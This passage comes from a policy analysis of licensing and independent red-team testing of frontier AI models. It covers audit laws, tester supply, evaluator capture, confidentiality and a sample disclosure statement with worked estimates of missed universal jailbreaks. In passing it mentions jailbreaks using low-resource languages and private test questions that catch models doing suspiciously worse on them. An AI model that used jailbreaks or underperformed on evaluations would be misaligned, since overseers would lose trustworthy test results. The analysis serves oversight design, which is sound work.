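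Illinois has gone furthest by making audits compulsory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only require developers to describe any outside testing they use. But an Illinois audit covers a company's catastrophic risk assessments and needn't include an attack on its models. None of the provisions in the survey sets a minimum time for attacks, guarantees access to a version of the model without safeguards or gives evaluators the right to publish.

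Kalkar and colleagues suggest ways to fill some of these gaps. Before the test, the evaluator would write a plan listing the information it needs. If the company refused a request, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. Officials would receive the full report, and the public would receive a structured statement of the result and its limits.

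### Are there enough qualified testers?

Suppose a law covered ten developers and required two tests a year, each with a 12-week attack. One team could complete about four tests a year, so the law would need five teams for each kind of risk that requires its own specialists. Kalkar and colleagues describe the current pool of evaluators as small and warn that many share friends and opinions with developers' staff. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that auditing capacity is concentrated in well-resourced places. This affects red-teaming quality because some successful jailbreaks have used languages that were scarce in the models' training data.

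Supporters reply that a law can create demand first and tighten its standards later. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and would let several organisations combine their expertise. In exceptional circumstances, DORA lets a bank hire testers who don't meet some of the criteria, if it takes steps to reduce the resulting risks.

Kalkar and colleagues also recommend proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, sometimes hidden in ordinary work so that evaluators don't know which cases are real. For red-teaming, examiners could give a team a model that the examiners know has a universal jailbreak and measure how long the team takes to find one. Readers would then have some idea how far to trust that team when it finds nothing. Because testers are scarce, it makes sense to begin with the few most capable models, but the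 shortage doesn't justify exempting those as well.

### Would more testing leak models or attacks?

Every additional tester could leak a developer's secrets or an unfixed jailbreak. Kalkar and colleagues would have officials check evaluators' security, keep the most sensitive material in controlled environments and withdraw the licence of anyone who mishandled it. Under DORA, the authority's test managers can also ask for reports without the sensitive details, so that officials don't have to store instructions for breaking into a bank's systems.

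Evaluators have secrets to protect too, including their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do suspiciously worse on them than on the others.

Newer techniques may let evaluators test a model without showing the developer their prompts. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts suits a fixed list of questions better than adaptive red-teaming, in which testers eventually have to show the developer what worked so that it can fix the model.

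Developers could also use leaks to justify controlling everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that contracts may need rules on storing, reviewing or deleting evaluators' notes, but warns that too much control over them would undermine the assessment. The notes could stay on the developer's premises in a store that only the evaluator and the regulator can open.

### Cost and delay for smaller developers

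A $1 million test would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. Supporters address this burden partly by exempting small companies. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act apply only to large developers, and DORA's duty applies mainly to firms whose failure could hurt the wider financial system. Kalkar and colleagues also propose sliding-scale fees and would require outside evaluation only where the possible harm justifies it.

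Exemptions based on company size could leave dangerous models untested, because a small company may be able to build one. A rule could instead require an outside test for any model that passed a threshold for, say, biological capability. Larger developers would subsidise the fees of companies that couldn't afford the test.

A three-month wait before each release could ruin a start-up, and subsidies don't shorten it. The Frontier Model Forum supports third-party assessment "where appropriate" instead of for every release. That flexibility is sensible for minor updates, but if the developer decides what is appropriate, the models under the most commercial pressure are also the most likely to miss a thorough test. A long test of an early version and a short test of the final one, as suggested earlier, would reduce the delay without leaving that choice to the developer.

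### Could developers capture licensed testers?

Licensed testers can still be tempted to please their clients. Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were government-designated, but banks paid them and could go elsewhere if they didn't like a rating. Risky mortgage securities ended up with top ratings. Connecticut's pilot could create a similar temptation, because a favourable verification may help a company in court and companies will have up to five bodies to choose from. The federal discussion draft would also shield licensed bodies from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so they would have less to fear from being careless.

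The best way to secure independence is to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund, unlike the pooled fund that Tech Policy Press suggested companies create themselves. A separate administrator would assign each evaluator and pay for completed stages of work. A company could object to an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but couldn't choose the replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the company nor the original evaluator could block. These tests would support adaptive testing as well as independence, because testers could attack the model again after repairs.

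They would also ban extra pay for finding more failures, so developers would have to run any bounties separately from the licensed test.

Even a central fund can be captured if all the evaluators and officials come from the same circles. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have faulted some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Kalkar and colleagues accept that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to contain than financial ones. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators. Retesting a random sample of the models that evaluators had passed would be a more direct check, because a missed jailbreak counts as a failure regardless of the testers'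 politics.

### A minimum disclosure statement

Legislators could require disclosure much sooner than they could build a licensing system. A developer that publicly cited an outside red-team test would have to publish a short statement of the test's terms, written by the testers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute already advises evaluators to explain the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. The draft statement below covers the six conditions of independence, filled in for an invented test.

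| Condition | What the statement discloses | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chose the testers, from which candidates, and any past or planned employment with the developer | The developer rehired a firm it had used twice before; one tester has applied for a job there |
| Payment | Who paid, the client's share of the testers' income, and any shares, free credits or bonuses | The developer paid; it provides 40% of the firm's income |
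| Access | The exact version, which safeguards were on, and what testers could see | The 3 September version, with filters on; replies only, no filter scores |
| Time | Dates, expert-hours, automated attempts, and any retest after repairs | Two testers for five days, 80 hours in all; no retest |
| Control of scope | Who chose the topics, banned methods and definition of success, and how far the best attack got | The developer chose chemical weapons and banned automated attacks; success meant answers to all ten questions, and the best attack got four |
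| Control of publication | Who could edit or block the report, whether redactions affect its conclusions, and how many other outside tests of the model remain unpublished | The developer could block it; no redactions; two other tests unpublished |

The developer would have to supply the number of unpublished tests, since the testers may not know it. A common scale for rating jailbreaks would make it easier to compare definitions of success across tests. The Frontier Model Forum has released such a scale for public comment until 21 December 2026 and plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

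Suppose the developer announces only that outside experts found no universal jailbreak. A reader who had put the chance that one exists at 50% might assume that four experts worked for 20 business days, or 640 hours in total. If such experts need 200 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and their hourly chance of success stays constant, they would miss an existing one only 4% of the time. The reader's estimate would then fall to about 4%.

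According to the statement, the testers had 80 hours. If finding a jailbreak again takes 200 hours on average, they would miss one 67% of the time, so the estimate should fall only to about 40%. If the hope of another contract led them to ease off after three days, it should fall only to 44%. The 200-hour average is probably too optimistic, because the testers had no filter scores and couldn't use automated attacks.

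The definition of success could affect the reported result even more. The best attack got answers to four of the ten questions. If it had got answers to eight, the developer could still have made the same announcement, though many experts would call that jailbreak universal.

The two unpublished tests may be the most important disclosure. Suppose all three teams worked independently for 80 hours, and the developer would have published any clean report and held back the rest. If a universal jailbreak existed, there would still be a 96% chance that at least one team missed it and gave the developer a clean report to publish. The reader's estimate of the chance that one exists should then be about 49%, almost the same as before the announcement.
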